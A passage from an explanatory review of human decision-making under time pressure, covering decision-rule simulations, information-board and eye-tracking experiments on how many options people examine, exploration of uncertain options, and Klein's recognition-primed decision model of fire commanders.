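| Weighted additive | Highest weighted total | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Equal weights | Highest total, ignoring the weights | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Lexicographic | Best on the most important attribute | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Lexicographic with near-ties | The same, but small differences count as ties | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Elimination by aspects | Last one left after eliminations | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
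| Elimination, then weighted additive | Eliminate down to three or fewer, then score them | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Elimination, then majority | Eliminate down to three or fewer, then compare in pairs | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Majority of attributes | Compare in pairs, keeping the winner on more attributes | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Satisficing | First one to meet every minimum | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
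| Random | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted additive rule was still the most accurate with 150 operations, but it did little better than chance with 50. In the largest problems it needed about 400 operations to score eight options, so 50 were enough to score only one. The lexicographic rule and elimination by aspects lost much less accuracy because they cover every option early on. Payne and colleagues conclude that under severe time pressure, it is better to examine all the options quickly than to examine only some of them thoroughly.

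The best short rule depended on the problem. When one attribute mattered far more than the rest, the lexicographic rule reached an accuracy of 0.90 with no time limit. It used an average of 60 operations, compared with 160 for the weighted additive rule. When the weights were similar and some options were plainly worse than others, adding up the unweighted ratings worked best under the tightest limit, with an accuracy of 0.72. In the other three kinds of problem, elimination by aspects came first or tied for first.

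Satisficing did badly throughout, but the simulation put it at a disadvantage. The minimums were fixed, and in the best-performing version each was set at 300 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. An option with eight random ratings has only about a 6% chance of meeting all eight minimums, so the simulated satisficer often found nothing acceptable and picked at random. Simon's satisficer would have lowered her standards instead. The accuracy measure also doesn't count the time saved by stopping early, which is the main attraction of satisficing.

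The simulation also treats every operation as taking the same time. Bettman and colleagues later found that multiplying takes nearly twice as long as reading a value, so the simulation probably underestimates how long the weighted additive rule takes.

### What people did with 15 or 25 seconds

To see whether people adapt in the same way, Payne and colleagues had 16 students at Duke University choose between gambles on an information board. Each problem offered four gambles, each with four possible payoffs of up to $9.99. All four gambles shared the same probabilities, so the probabilities worked like attribute weights. The board had 20 cells, four for the probabilities and 16 for the payoffs, and a cell stayed open only while the mouse was on it. Every student made 40 choices, half with no time limit and half with a limit of 15 seconds. In pilot tests, people had taken about 50 seconds without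 a limit.

The students showed all three responses to time pressure, though not equally clearly. They worked faster, spending 0.49 seconds on each cell they opened instead of 0.67. They also opened cells about 17 times per problem instead of 35, so on average they could not have seen the whole board. This reduction saved more time than the faster pace did. They also focused slightly more on important information, with the share of looking time spent on the most likely outcome rising from 37% to 40%.

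The evidence that the students changed their rule is weaker. The researchers scored the order of search from −1, for always moving between options on the same attribute, to +1, for always moving between attributes of the same option. The deadline shifted the average from −0.22 to −0.28, in the direction of rules such as elimination by aspects. But a difference this large could arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The students also divided their time more unevenly between attributes under the deadline, and this difference was statistically significant.

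The students adapted their search far more to the type of gamble than to time pressure. The average was −0.12 when the four probabilities were similar and −0.37 when they were very unequal. This difference makes sense if the students cared about accuracy, since unequal probabilities make the lexicographic rule more accurate but no quicker.

Considering only the most likely outcome could still cost people money. In one set of gambles, a single outcome had an 86% chance of occurring. Someone who compared only the payoffs for that outcome would have picked a gamble worth $6.93 on average, although another was worth $7.67. The two gambles' payoffs for that outcome differed by only 12 cents.

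The deadline made choices worse at first. On the scale from the simulation, accuracy in the first half of the session was 0.33 with the deadline and 0.63 without it. In the second half, it was 0.63 with the deadline and 0.61 without it, so after some practice the students chose about as well in 15 seconds as they did with no time limit. This measure counts the gamble with the highest average payoff as the best, which may be unfair to students who preferred a safer one.

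A second experiment gave ten other students 25 seconds. They also spent roughly a tenth of a second less on each cell, and opened about 23 cells instead of 37. The share of time they spent on the most likely outcome rose from 31% to 33%, which could be chance. The order of their search changed with the type of gamble but not with the deadline.

Based on the two experiments together, Payne and colleagues suggest that as time pressure grows, people first speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and change their rule only when that is not enough. This order is plausible, because working a little faster requires no new plan. However, it rests on a comparison between 16 students with one deadline and 10 with another, not on following the same people as the time limit tightened. Ten students may also be too few to reveal a small change in the order of search.

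### When every second costs money

When time has an opportunity cost, each second spent deciding matters from the start, whereas there is no penalty for using all the time before a deadline. In *When time is money*, Payne, Bettman and Luce simulated problems in which delay reduced the value of a choice, and found that the lexicographic rule was very attractive under those conditions.

When delay reduces a prize's value, a quicker decision rule can leave someone better off even if it picks a less valuable prize. As a rough example, suppose a prize loses 1% of its original value every second. At the average speeds of Bettman and colleagues' participants, choosing among four options with three attributes would take 48 seconds with the weighted additive rule and 19 seconds with the lexicographic rule. The slower chooser would keep 52% of her prize's value and the quicker one 81%. The quicker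 chooser would end up with more if her prize was originally worth more than about 64% as much as the slower one's.

Payne, Bettman and Luce then ran two experiments with real people. They asked some participants to aim for accuracy and others to save effort, and varied how unequal the probabilities were and how strongly the outcomes were correlated. People generally adapted when delay cost them money, but they failed to when different features of the problem required opposite responses. In particular, when delay was costly, people who aimed for accuracy earned less on average than those who aimed to save effort. Presumably they kept checking figures even when the delay lost them more money than a better choice could gain. A renter who tries to be careful could make the same mistake and lose good flats to other people.

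In *Inferences under time pressure*, Rieskamp and Hoffrage had participants search an information board and then make inferences, which are judgments that can be right or wrong. They found that participants used one simple rule under both kinds of time pressure. Pachur (2022) cites this finding as evidence that people rely more on noncompensatory rules under time pressure. He adds that people also do so when doing a second task at the same time, and that such rules suit problems in which one attribute matters much more than the others.

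### Dropping the least useful information

People in a hurry may drop attributes gradually, rather than going straight from using all of them to using one, as the lexicographic rule does. Oh (2017), in *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Satisficing Decision Making*, had participants predict which of two pictures was more likely to win. Each picture combined four attributes, and participants learned from wins and losses how much each attribute mattered. They had two seconds per choice while learning, then made some choices with the same limit and others with only 750 milliseconds, or 500 in a second experiment.

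Half a second is too short for anyone to open cells on a board, so Oh inferred people's strategies from their choices. She compared 16 strategies that differed in which attributes they used or how they applied them. One combined all four attributes, and another was take-the-best, a lexicographic rule. She found that people under pressure followed a strategy she calls "Drop-the-Worst", ignoring the least informative attributes and continuing to use the most informative ones. *Satisficing in split-second decision making is characterized by strategic cue discounting* (2016), an earlier paper by Oh and colleagues, reports the same finding, using "cue" to mean an attribute that helps to predict the answer.

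*Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* reports that the strategy that best fitted human participants' choices used all four attributes with no time pressure, three under moderate pressure and two under intense pressure. Even under intense pressure, the typical participant seems to have combined two pieces of information. These are the best-fitting strategies for groups, so some individuals may have used more or fewer attributes.

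This makes filtration harder to distinguish from a change of rule than the three responses suggest. A renter who ignores the kitchen but still weighs rent against commute has filtered her information and kept her rule. If she keeps dropping attributes until only rent is left, she will choose as the lexicographic rule prescribes, without having decided to change rules.

Hurried people may also use the same rule less reliably. According to *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, Olschewski and Rieskamp modelled choices between gambles both with simple rules and with a model in which people's preferences vary randomly between choices. They found that people under time pressure used noncompensatory strategies more and were more likely to choose risky gambles. Researchers who test only for simple rules could mistake some of the random variation,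 or a greater preference for risk, for a change of rule.

People can also save time by ignoring the other people involved in a decision. *Complexity, attention, and choice in games under time constraints* (2018) covers games in which each player's payoff depended on the other's choice. The researchers ranked decision rules by how many elementary operations they take, much as Bettman and colleagues did. One of the more complex rules was to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by changing alone. A simpler one, called Level 1, was to choose whatever pays best if the other player picks at random.

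Under time pressure, players moved from complex rules to simpler ones, especially Level 1. They were also more likely to never look at the other player's payoffs, which turned the game into an ordinary choice between options. They did not earn significantly less. This may be because equilibrium play works well only against an opponent who also follows it, and hurried opponents often don't.

### Can a simple rule be slow?

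Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) argue in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both* that a simple rule can use very little information and still be slow to apply, so it may not suit people in a hurry. They compared two simple rules for choosing between two options. With take-the-best, a person compares the options on the most important attribute and moves to the next only if they tie. With tallying, a person counts how many attributes favour each option and ignores how important they are. Take-the-best usually needs less information, but a person has to find the right attribute first and ignore the others.

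In their first experiment, 206 people recruited online judged which of two countries would have the higher gross domestic product the next year. They saw seven economic statistics for each, with a tick for the better country, a red cross for the worse and an equals sign for a tie. The order of the statistics changed on every trial. The researchers told each participant which of the two rules to use, trained them in it, and tested them both with no time limit and with two seconds per choice.

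With no time limit, people using take-the-best were slower than people tallying. With the limit, the take-the-best group applied their rule correctly much less often, while the tallying group did as well as before. Some people using take-the-best seemed to consider only the first one or two attributes, though they sometimes needed the third. Many had found the rule hard from the start. The researchers excluded 26 of the 99 people in the take-the-best group, but only one of the 107 in the tallying group, for not mastering their rule during practice or missing too many deadlines.

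The second experiment, with 194 new participants, changed only the display. The statistics now appeared in order of importance, so people using take-the-best could start at the top and read down. Words such as "better" and "worse" replaced the coloured marks, so people tallying could no longer see at a glance which country had more ticks. These changes reversed the results, with tallying now slower and more impaired by the time limit.

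The operation counts don't reflect this difference because each reading counts the same, however easy or hard it is. In the renter's table, the rents are all in one column, so she can scan down it. If they appeared in a different place in each of four long advertisements, finding them could take longer than forming an overall impression of each flat.

Bobadilla-Suarez and Love told people which rule to use, so their experiments show which rules people can carry out quickly, but not which ones they choose on their own. The two may well be connected. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love suggest that people might pick whichever rule is easiest to use with the display in front of them, which would explain why so many participants used attribute-based rules on boards that lined up the attributes in columns.

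Some evidence also suggests that people can weigh all the attributes of their options quickly. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* compares this strategy with take-the-best, using the example of two hotels. They cost the same, so take-the-best moves to the next most important attribute, meeting facilities, and selects hotel B. A weighted sum of all the attributes favours hotel A, which is better in other respects. In *Fast and effective* (2018), Brusovansky and colleagues found that people who weighed all the attributes chose more accurately than others and took no longer. They see this as support for an automatic process that forms a weighted average without step-by-step arithmetic.

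If such an automatic process exists, the count of 47 operations describes how a person would deliberately calculate a weighted total, not how she forms an overall impression. This would weaken the case that a shortage of time forces people to drop attributes. But the comparison is between people who used different strategies, and those who weighed everything may have been better at the task. Oh's participants had learned the attributes well and needed only to glance at a picture, yet they still dropped some attributes when they had less than a second. An automatic process may therefore let people combine more information in a short time without removing the limit altogether.

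### How people learn which rule to use

The best rule depends on the time available, how unequal the attributes are and even the layout of the page, so a person needs some way to choose one. The traditional answer is that she weighs the advantages and disadvantages of each rule and picks the one with the best balance. This weighing also takes time, which brings back the regress from the previous section.

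Rieskamp argues in *The importance of learning when making inferences* that people learn from experience which strategies succeed and fail. A renter who once chose on rent alone and was happy with the result is more likely to do so again. This takes no calculation, but if she learns only that a rule works in general, she may keep using it when the situation changes. People are more flexible than that. When Payne and colleagues mixed hurried and unhurried problems in random order, the same students changed how they searched from one problem to the next.

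Lieder and Griffiths offer an account that combines learning with flexibility. In their theory, a person learns to predict how accurate each rule will be and how long it will take, based on features of the problem. When a new problem comes up, she uses these predictions to select the rule with the best balance of accuracy and time. In simplified form, she picks the rule for which

predicted accuracy − (cost of time × predicted duration)

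is highest. After each decision, she compares what happened with what she had predicted and corrects her predictions for next time.

For example, suppose the renter has learned that choosing on rent alone takes about a minute and works well when the flats are otherwise similar, while scoring every flat takes ten minutes and works well nearly always. With a free afternoon, she can spare the ten minutes and scores them all. If the office closes in five minutes, she compares only the rents. She can make this switch the first time she faces such a deadline because she knows how long each rule takes. Someone who had learned only that scoring usually works would have to fail a few times before giving it up.

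The theory also explains why a person can choose a rule quickly. She has already done most of the work over many earlier decisions, so she only has to make a rough prediction. This does not fully remove the regress, since the prediction also takes time, but that time can be short enough to ignore.

Lieder and Griffiths's account fits the improvement that Payne and colleagues saw in the second half of their session, and in one respect fits it better than learning from success and failure does. The students chose 40 gambles but did not learn what any of them paid until the end, when the researchers played out one at random, so they had no wins or losses to learn from. They did hear a beep whenever their 15 seconds ran out, from which they could tell that their way of comparing the gambles was too slow. However, the experiment cannot rule out that they improved just by getting used to the mouse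 and the shrinking clock.

A person who learns in this way can still choose badly in a hurry. If she has rarely had to decide under a deadline, she may misjudge how long things take, as the students' low accuracy in the first half suggests. If she never finds out how good the rejected flats were, she may go on believing that choosing by rent works well.

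## How many of the available options people look at

A renter opens a web page with photographs of sixteen flats. If the page will close in a few seconds, she can look properly at only some of them. A list of rents would let her check all sixteen on one attribute, but she has to look at photographs one at a time. How many flats she looks at depends on how fast she looks, when she stops and how long the page stays open.

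### Sixteen snacks in three seconds

Reutskaja and colleagues simulated a hurried trip to the supermarket in a laboratory. Forty-one hungry students at the California Institute of Technology rated 70 familiar snacks from −5 to 5. Each student also made 75 choices from photographs of 4, 9 or 16 snacks, with three seconds for each choice and a warning beep after two. At the end, the researchers picked one of these choices at random. The student could eat the snack chosen in that round, or lost $3 if they had missed the deadline. An eye tracker recorded where the students were looking fifty times a second.

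| | 4 snacks | 9 snacks | 16 snacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number looked at | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Share of the set looked at | 83% | 54% | 34% |
| Average time to choose | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.1 s |
| How often they chose the best snack they had seen | 76% | 73% | 69% |
| Quality of the choice | 71% | 58% | 50% |

The last row compares the student's rating of the chosen snack with their ratings of the whole set. A snack with an average rating scores 0%, and the favourite scores 100%.

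When there were more snacks, the students looked at each one more briefly, for 0.31 seconds in the largest sets and 0.37 in the smallest. They also took slightly longer to choose. Together these changes let them look at about two more snacks in the largest sets, which had twelve more than the smallest.

The three-second deadline put people under more time pressure when they had more snacks to choose from. Looking at four snacks takes about a second and a half, so three seconds was plenty. Looking at nine takes about 3.2 seconds, more than they had. Yet even with sixteen snacks, they typically chose with almost a second to spare. Reutskaja and colleagues think the $3 penalty for missing the deadline made them cautious.

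### Three models of when to stop

The researchers compared three models of how the students searched. In all of them, a student looks at snacks in an order unrelated to how much she likes them, and usually chooses the best one she has seen. The models differ in when she stops looking.

In the optimal search model, there is no penalty for looking, so the student looks at every snack if she can, and otherwise keeps looking until she has just enough time left to choose. Her chance of stopping should stay near zero for most of the trial and then jump to 100%.

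In the satisficing model, a person choosing a snack takes the first one she sees that meets her standard, and keeps looking until she finds one or runs out of time. Her chance of stopping should be near zero after seeing a snack below the standard and 100% after seeing one that meets it, however early she finds it.

In the hybrid model, a person choosing a snack may stop after looking at any new one. She is more likely to stop the more time has passed and the more highly she rates the best snack so far. If her favourite chocolate bar is the second thing she sees, she is more likely to stop than if she has seen only crisps she dislikes, but she may well look at a few more snacks and then go back to the chocolate.

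The students' behaviour fitted the hybrid model best. With four snacks, the chance that a new snack was the last one they looked at rose gradually from about 0% for the first to 87% for the fourth. With sixteen, it had reached only 50% by the eighth. The chance also rose gradually with the snack's rating, and never went above 50%, even for top-rated snacks with more than a second left.

Part of this pattern could come from averaging. If one student accepts any snack rated 2 or higher and another only those rated 4 or higher, each may have a sharp cut-off while their average rises in steps. But both should stop at a snack rated 5, so different standards don't explain why students so often kept looking after finding one. Students looked at three snacks a second, so their eyes may also have moved on before they decided to accept a snack. The researchers' test would then count a satisficer as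 someone who kept searching.

Reutskaja and colleagues also simulated the hybrid model and found that it matched the students' average response times, number of looks and choice quality fairly well. This match is limited evidence for the model because they had chosen its settings to fit response times and choice quality. Only the number of looks tested the model independently, and the model slightly overestimated it. The hybrid also includes the other two models as extreme cases, so it can fit a wider range of data than either. The gradual rise in stopping is a better reason to prefer the hybrid.

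### What the students missed

With sixteen snacks, the students had seen the best one in only 43% of trials by the time they first looked back at a snack they had already seen. Their choices were still halfway in value between an average snack and the best, because a large set usually contains several good options. The same would be true of flats. If sixteen flats have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best averages 0.94, while the best of any five averages 0.83. A renter who looks at only five at random and takes the best gets about three quarters of the way from an average flat to the best one.

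The students fell short of this partly because they did not always choose the best snack they had seen. They chose it 83% of the time if it was the last new snack they had looked at, but only 38% of the time if they had seen it four looks earlier. Reutskaja and colleagues suggest that the students sometimes forgot where it was. Looking at more options therefore takes more time and also makes it harder to find an earlier one again.

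### Choosing without a deadline

The snack experiment gave every student three seconds, so it cannot show how many snacks they would have looked at with more time. Thomas et al., in *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, ran a similar experiment with no time limit for deciding. Their 49 participants each made 200 choices from sets of 9, 16, 25 or 36 snacks.

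These participants also left some snacks unseen. The share of the set they looked at fell by about 1.5 percentage points for each extra snack, or roughly 40 points from the smallest sets to the largest. Their chance of stopping rose with time and with the value of the best snack so far, as in the hybrid model. They chose the last snack they had looked at in only 45% of trials, whereas a strict satisficer who had not seen the whole set would always choose it. People can therefore leave options unseen, and become gradually more likely to stop looking, even without a deadline.

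The deadline may affect which options people look at. The hurried students looked at snacks that were only slightly better than average, and this did not improve during the trial. The unhurried participants increasingly looked at snacks they liked, and often went back to ones they had already seen. They chose the best snack they had seen 84% of the time, regardless of the size of the set. With time to go back, they seem to have avoided the memory problem the hurried students had.

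Besides the deadline, the two experiments differed in how often participants saw each snack. Thomas et al. used 80 snacks and showed each one about fifty times, so participants could learn to search for particular favourites, as the researchers acknowledge. In the three-second experiment, each snack appeared only about ten times. The extra practice may explain some of the difference in where people looked.

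Thomas et al. also found that people were more likely to choose whichever snack they had looked at longest, even after allowing for how much they liked it. In the hybrid model, by contrast, looking at a snack for longer makes no difference once a student has seen it. Models in which looking at a snack raises its value fitted most participants better than models in which it does not. If people choose this way, a short deadline leaves some options unseen and also favours whichever ones the person happens to look at longest. However, Thomas et al. did not control where people looked, and they note that people may instead look longer at a snack because it appeals to them more than usual at that moment.

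More recent work shows that the number of options people look at can vary even without a deadline. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, let people take as long as they liked to choose from 6, 12, 16 or 24 posters. In the first experiment, 17 participants looked at 81% of the posters when the set came from those they had rated lowest, and 69% when it came from those they had rated highest. Satisficing would produce the same pattern, because people find an acceptable option sooner when most of the options are good.

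In a second experiment, participants looked at 69% of the posters in sets that included some they had already bookmarked as favourites, and 77% in sets without any bookmarked posters. Both kinds of set were equally well rated, so a fixed standard doesn't explain the difference. Seo and colleagues conclude that people put in less effort when a choice feels easier. Another possible explanation is that participants remembered their bookmarks and looked for them.

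In the first experiment, people choosing among attractive posters also made choices that fell further short of the best one in the set. Seo and colleagues attribute this to reduced effort. But the attractive posters differed more in their ratings than the unattractive ones did, so a wrong choice could fall further short of the best.

### Where an option sits on the screen

If people look at only a third of their options, they can easily miss a good one because of its position. Reutskaja and colleagues placed the snacks at random, so any preference for a position had nothing to do with the snacks there. Before each trial, the students had to look at a cross in the middle of the screen, and 95% of their first looks went to the middle snack of nine or the middle four of sixteen.

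Where the students looked affected what they chose. They chose the middle snack of nine about 60% more often than average, and the middle four of sixteen about 25% more often. With only four snacks, when they had time to see everything, they had a small tendency to choose from the top row. Choice quality was 91% in trials where a student's favourites were in the places they looked at most, and 30% in trials where their least liked snacks were there.

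Having people start by looking at a cross in the middle of the display probably exaggerates the advantage of the options there. A shopper who walks up to a shelf may start looking anywhere, but is likely to see the options near that point and miss some of the others. A seller who knows where hurried shoppers look first could put the most profitable product there.

Participants in the study by Thomas et al. also looked first at the middle of the screen, then moved to the top left corner and worked down. They spent more time on snacks in some positions than in others, but position had no clear effect on which snack they chose. Seo and colleagues found no part of the screen that people consistently favoured. One explanation is that where people start matters less the longer they search, because they have time to move on to options they like better. A deadline would then make position matter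 more by ending the search early.

Position can still matter in a slower search if each option takes effort to evaluate. This may be why people who worked down the screen in Caplin and colleagues' experiment with written-out sums did worse when the best option was near the bottom. People can recognise a photograph of a familiar chocolate bar in a third of a second, but they might need ten seconds or more to work out a long sum.

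### What happens when the deadline changes

To isolate the effect of a deadline, researchers have to give people the same choice with different amounts of time. Pieters and Warlop (1998), in *Visual Attention During Brand Choice*, tracked people's eyes as they chose between brands. Under time pressure, people scanned faster, skipped some information and changed the order in which they looked at things. They skipped more of the ingredient text and less of the pictures. A person who skips text considers fewer attributes but may still look at every brand.

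Most of the newer experiments use only two options, so people can skip at most one. In *Time to Pay Attention?*, people with little time often chose after looking at only one option. When they looked at both, they tended to choose the second, which the researchers had not predicted. The researchers suggested that people were satisficing, meaning they accepted the first option if it was good enough and were more likely to look at the second if it was not. As this explanation implies, the value of the first option predicted whether people looked at the second, but how strongly depended on which option they saw first and on whether the outcomes were described as gains or losses. The results fit a simple good-enough standard only in part, and because the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the data, it needs a new test.

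Gong and colleagues found that when people had one second to choose between a certain sum and a gamble, they looked at the certain sum 2.7 times on average and the gamble 2.3 times. With no time limit, they looked at the gamble more often, 5.7 times compared with 4.1 for the certain sum. These averages suggest that hurried people usually looked at both options but spent a smaller share of their effort on the gamble, which was harder to evaluate. However, the averages don't show how often people skipped an option completely.

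In *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, people played two games in which they made decisions about sharing money. In one game, they looked up information 1.4 times per decision under a tight time limit and 2.2 times under a looser one. In the other, they did so 1.7 and 2.2 times. The tighter deadline shortened the search, but these figures count pieces of information, so they don't show that people considered fewer options.

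There is strong evidence that deadlines make people look at less information, but less evidence on whether people look at fewer options. The experiments with many options kept the time limit fixed, and most of those that varied the time limit offered only two options. An experiment could measure the effect directly by showing people the same sixteen snacks for three, six and twelve seconds.

### Stress without a shortage of time

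Stress may also make people stop early, even when they have time to continue. In one experiment, 101 students solved decision problems on a computer with no time limit. Some were under stress they could control, some were under stress they could not control, and the rest were under no stress. Students under either kind of stress were more likely to answer before they had considered all the options, and went through them less systematically. Whether they could control the stress made no difference. How students went through the options was also related to whether they answered correctly.

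Some of the narrowing in experiments with deadlines could therefore come from stress, and a rough calculation for the snack experiment suggests how much. With sixteen snacks, students spent about 0.31 seconds on each new one and about half a second looking back and making their choice. At that pace, they could have looked at about eight snacks in three seconds, but they looked at 5.5. Of the ten or so they missed, even a calm student would not have had time for about eight. Stress could explain the other two or three, but so could caution about the penalty or having already found something they liked, since people also skip options when they aren't hurried.

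In the snack experiment, people looked at fewer options mostly because they did not have time to look at more. Lack of time would not explain this under a looser deadline. A renter with an hour to look at sixteen photographs can see them all, so if she stops after five, she may be stressed, or one of the five may have been good enough.

### Trying uncertain options

A person can learn most of what she needs to know about a familiar snack from a photograph, but she can learn about some options only by choosing them. Once the renter has moved in, for example, she won't know how good a local café is until she has eaten there. Each day she can return to a lunch place she likes or explore a new one. Exploring may get her a worse lunch today, but what she learns could improve all her later ones.

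*Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2022) reports an online study of this kind of choice with 99 people. In each of 40 rounds, participants made 20 choices between four keys that gave varying numbers of points. The keys differed in the average number of points they gave, in how much that number varied, or in both, and participants could learn about a key only by pressing it. In some rounds they had unlimited time for each choice. In the others they had 0.4 seconds per choice and earned nothing if they were too slow.

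Under time pressure, participants spread their choices less evenly over the four keys and earned less. Their odds of pressing the same key again were 40% higher. Their decision to repeat a key also depended less on its last payout, so they more often stuck with a poor one. When all four keys had the same average payout, participants with unlimited time were more likely to choose the key whose payouts varied most, but time pressure weakened this preference.

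To separate the reasons for a choice, Wu and colleagues estimated how attractive each key was to a participant at each moment:

attractiveness = α × (expected payout + β × uncertainty) + γ if it was the last key pressed

The expected payout and the uncertainty come from a model that learns from the same payouts the participant has seen. A higher β means the participant is more drawn to keys she knows little about. A higher γ means she is more inclined to repeat her last choice, whatever it paid. A lower α means her choices depend less on payouts and uncertainty, and so look more random.

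Under time pressure, the average β fell from 0.26 to 0.16, γ rose from 1.58 to 1.91 and α fell from 9.2 to 7.3. To illustrate the change in β, suppose the renter is sure her usual café is worth 6 out of 10 and expects a new one to be worth 5, with an uncertainty of 5. Leaving habit aside, the new café is worth 5 + 0.26 × 5 = 6.3 to her when she has time, so she leans towards trying it. When she is in a hurry, it is worth 5 + 0.16 × 5 = 5.8, so she leans towards the usual one. The higher γ also makes her more likely to go back to wherever she ate yesterday.

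With unlimited time, participants tended to try the keys they knew least about around the third choice of a round. This phase almost disappeared under time pressure. Participants also took longer to choose uncertain keys, which suggests that thinking about uncertainty takes time that hurried people don't have. Wu and colleagues see the change as a sensible way to save mental effort. Repeating a choice may also be physically easier, because the finger is already on the key and 0.4 seconds leaves little time to move it. This could explain a higher γ, but it is less clear why it would lower β, which the model estimates separately.

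Earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people explore uncertain options more or repeat their earlier choices. Wu and colleagues' results suggest one way both could happen. A lower α makes choices more random, which can look like exploration, while a lower β means people seek less new information. The effect may also depend on what people stand to gain or lose. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people could gain points but not lose them, and some earlier work found that time pressure makes people avoid uncertainty about gains but seek it when facing losses.

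Exploring less can also affect later choices. If the renter looks at only five of sixteen photographs today, she can look at the rest tomorrow, provided the flats are still available. But if she is in a hurry every lunchtime and always goes to the same café, she never learns whether the one next door is better, so she has no reason to change when she has a free hour.

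## How many options people think of

Suppose the renter comes home to find water dripping through her kitchen ceiling. She has to come up with her own options, such as shutting off the water, ringing the landlord or knocking on the door upstairs. She may think of several and compare them, or she may do the first thing that comes to mind. Whether acting on her first idea is a mistake depends on how good her first ideas tend to be.

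### What fire commanders did

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) is a well-known study of decisions made under time pressure. The researchers interviewed 26 American fire officers, who had 23 years of experience on average, about 32 incidents that had been unusual or hard to command. Nearly all of the incidents were fires. The researchers expected the officers to compare just two options, because they would have no time to consider many.

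Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then went back over it along a timeline to find decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. Interviewers found 156 of these across all the interviews. The officers often couldn't name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice would have tried, and sometimes suggested options themselves.

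The researchers then sorted the decisions by how the officer had reached them. In 127 cases (81%), he recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. In 18 cases (12%), he consciously compared two or more options. In the other 11 (7%), he faced something unfamiliar and had to devise a response. The officers estimated that they made 132 of the decisions in under a minute. Most officers didn't feel that they had been making decisions.

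Even when officers compared options, they did so briefly. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned down. He could use what was left of the staircase or a hand ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer. Officers usually settled such choices on one consideration, such as safety or time, much as in the lexicographic rule.

### From recognition to action

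Klein and colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model to explain what the officers described. A commander first recognises the situation as typical of a kind he has met many times. He then knows what to aim for and what should happen next, and a typical action comes to mind. If he has time, he imagines carrying it out and looks for anything that could go wrong. He goes ahead with it, adjusts it, or rejects it and considers the next most typical action. If he has no time, he acts on his first idea.

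One officer imagined a rescue in this way before freeing an unconscious driver from a crashed car. The standard method was to prise the car open with a hydraulic tool, and his crew were already shouting for it. But he had noticed that the roof supports were severed, and thought they might push the roof off and lift the driver out. He spent a few seconds picturing how they would turn the man and support his back, then pictured it again. The plan still seemed to work, so he gave the order, and the rescue succeeded.

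A commander can also sense that he has misread a situation when events don't match his expectations. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was very hot but strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they usually do.

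### Satisficing one option at a time

A third officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging on the metal supports of a highway sign while two of his crew held on to her. He first thought of the harness rescuers normally used, but it fastened from the front and she was lying face down. Turning her over would endanger her and the crew, and fastening it from behind would strain her back. He then thought of a rescue strap, which had the same problem. Every other way he thought of to use the strap was too complicated to talk his crew through. He finally remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which fastens easily from behind, and called for one. He had considered four options in less than a minute without comparing any two of them.

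This is satisficing, since the officer took the first option that seemed good enough. Klein and colleagues point out that Simon did not explain how people can reliably find a workable option without first thinking of many. Simon also admitted that he could not predict the order in which people come across their options. The recognition-primed model explains both for experienced people. They think of the most typical action first, and it is typical because it has usually worked.

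The officer also judged his options differently from the renter, who can check a flat against a maximum rent and commute. With no such list, he imagined using each piece of equipment and rejected it if he foresaw a serious problem.

He didn't foresee that the belt, which was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, would be too loose for the woman. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. This had never occurred to him because rescuers no longer thought of rope as a main tool. Unlike a person choosing from a list, someone who has to think of her own options may never find out how many she missed.

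### Experience or haste?

These accounts depend on memory. The officers could easily have forgotten options they had briefly considered, because their thoughts had lasted seconds and 13 of the 32 incidents had happened more than a year before the interview. They insisted that they hadn't compared options, even when the interviewers pushed them to recall others. This makes it less likely that they were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, but it does not rule out forgetting. The researchers also did not formally test whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way. They present the model as a hypothesis suggested by the interviews.

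The officers were also both hurried and highly experienced, so either haste or experience could explain why they considered only one option. The researchers also judged from each timeline how urgent the decision had been, so their figures allow a rough check. They reported separately on one fire, which burned for a week at an oil pumping station and was unlike anything the local officers had seen.

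| Situation | Decisions | Recognised what to do | Compared options | Devised a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire stable or might spread | 42 | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| Control about to be lost | 55 | 85% | 9% | 5% |
| Lives in immediate danger | 37 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Pumping-station fire | 22 | 45% | 36% | 18% |

The officers compared options only slightly more often when they had a few minutes to spare, and the 12% in the top row represents just five decisions. If haste were the main reason for considering only one option, the difference should have been much larger. Klein and colleagues note that a person may decide quickly because he can, even if he doesn't have to.

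At the pumping station, the officers compared options three times as often as in the calmest of the other situations. One recalled that "our heads were like stone". They eventually brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw immediately what to do. This suggests that people consider one option when they have the experience to recognise a good one. However, the officers also had days to decide and usually decided as a group, so inexperience may not be the only reason they compared more options.

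The officers may also have deliberated earlier, while working out what was happening. The researchers' estimates leave out that time and cover only the time an officer took to choose an action. Someone who spends five minutes finding the source of a fire and five seconds deciding where to point the hose has thought hard about the problem, even if he considered only one option.

### Are first ideas good ones?

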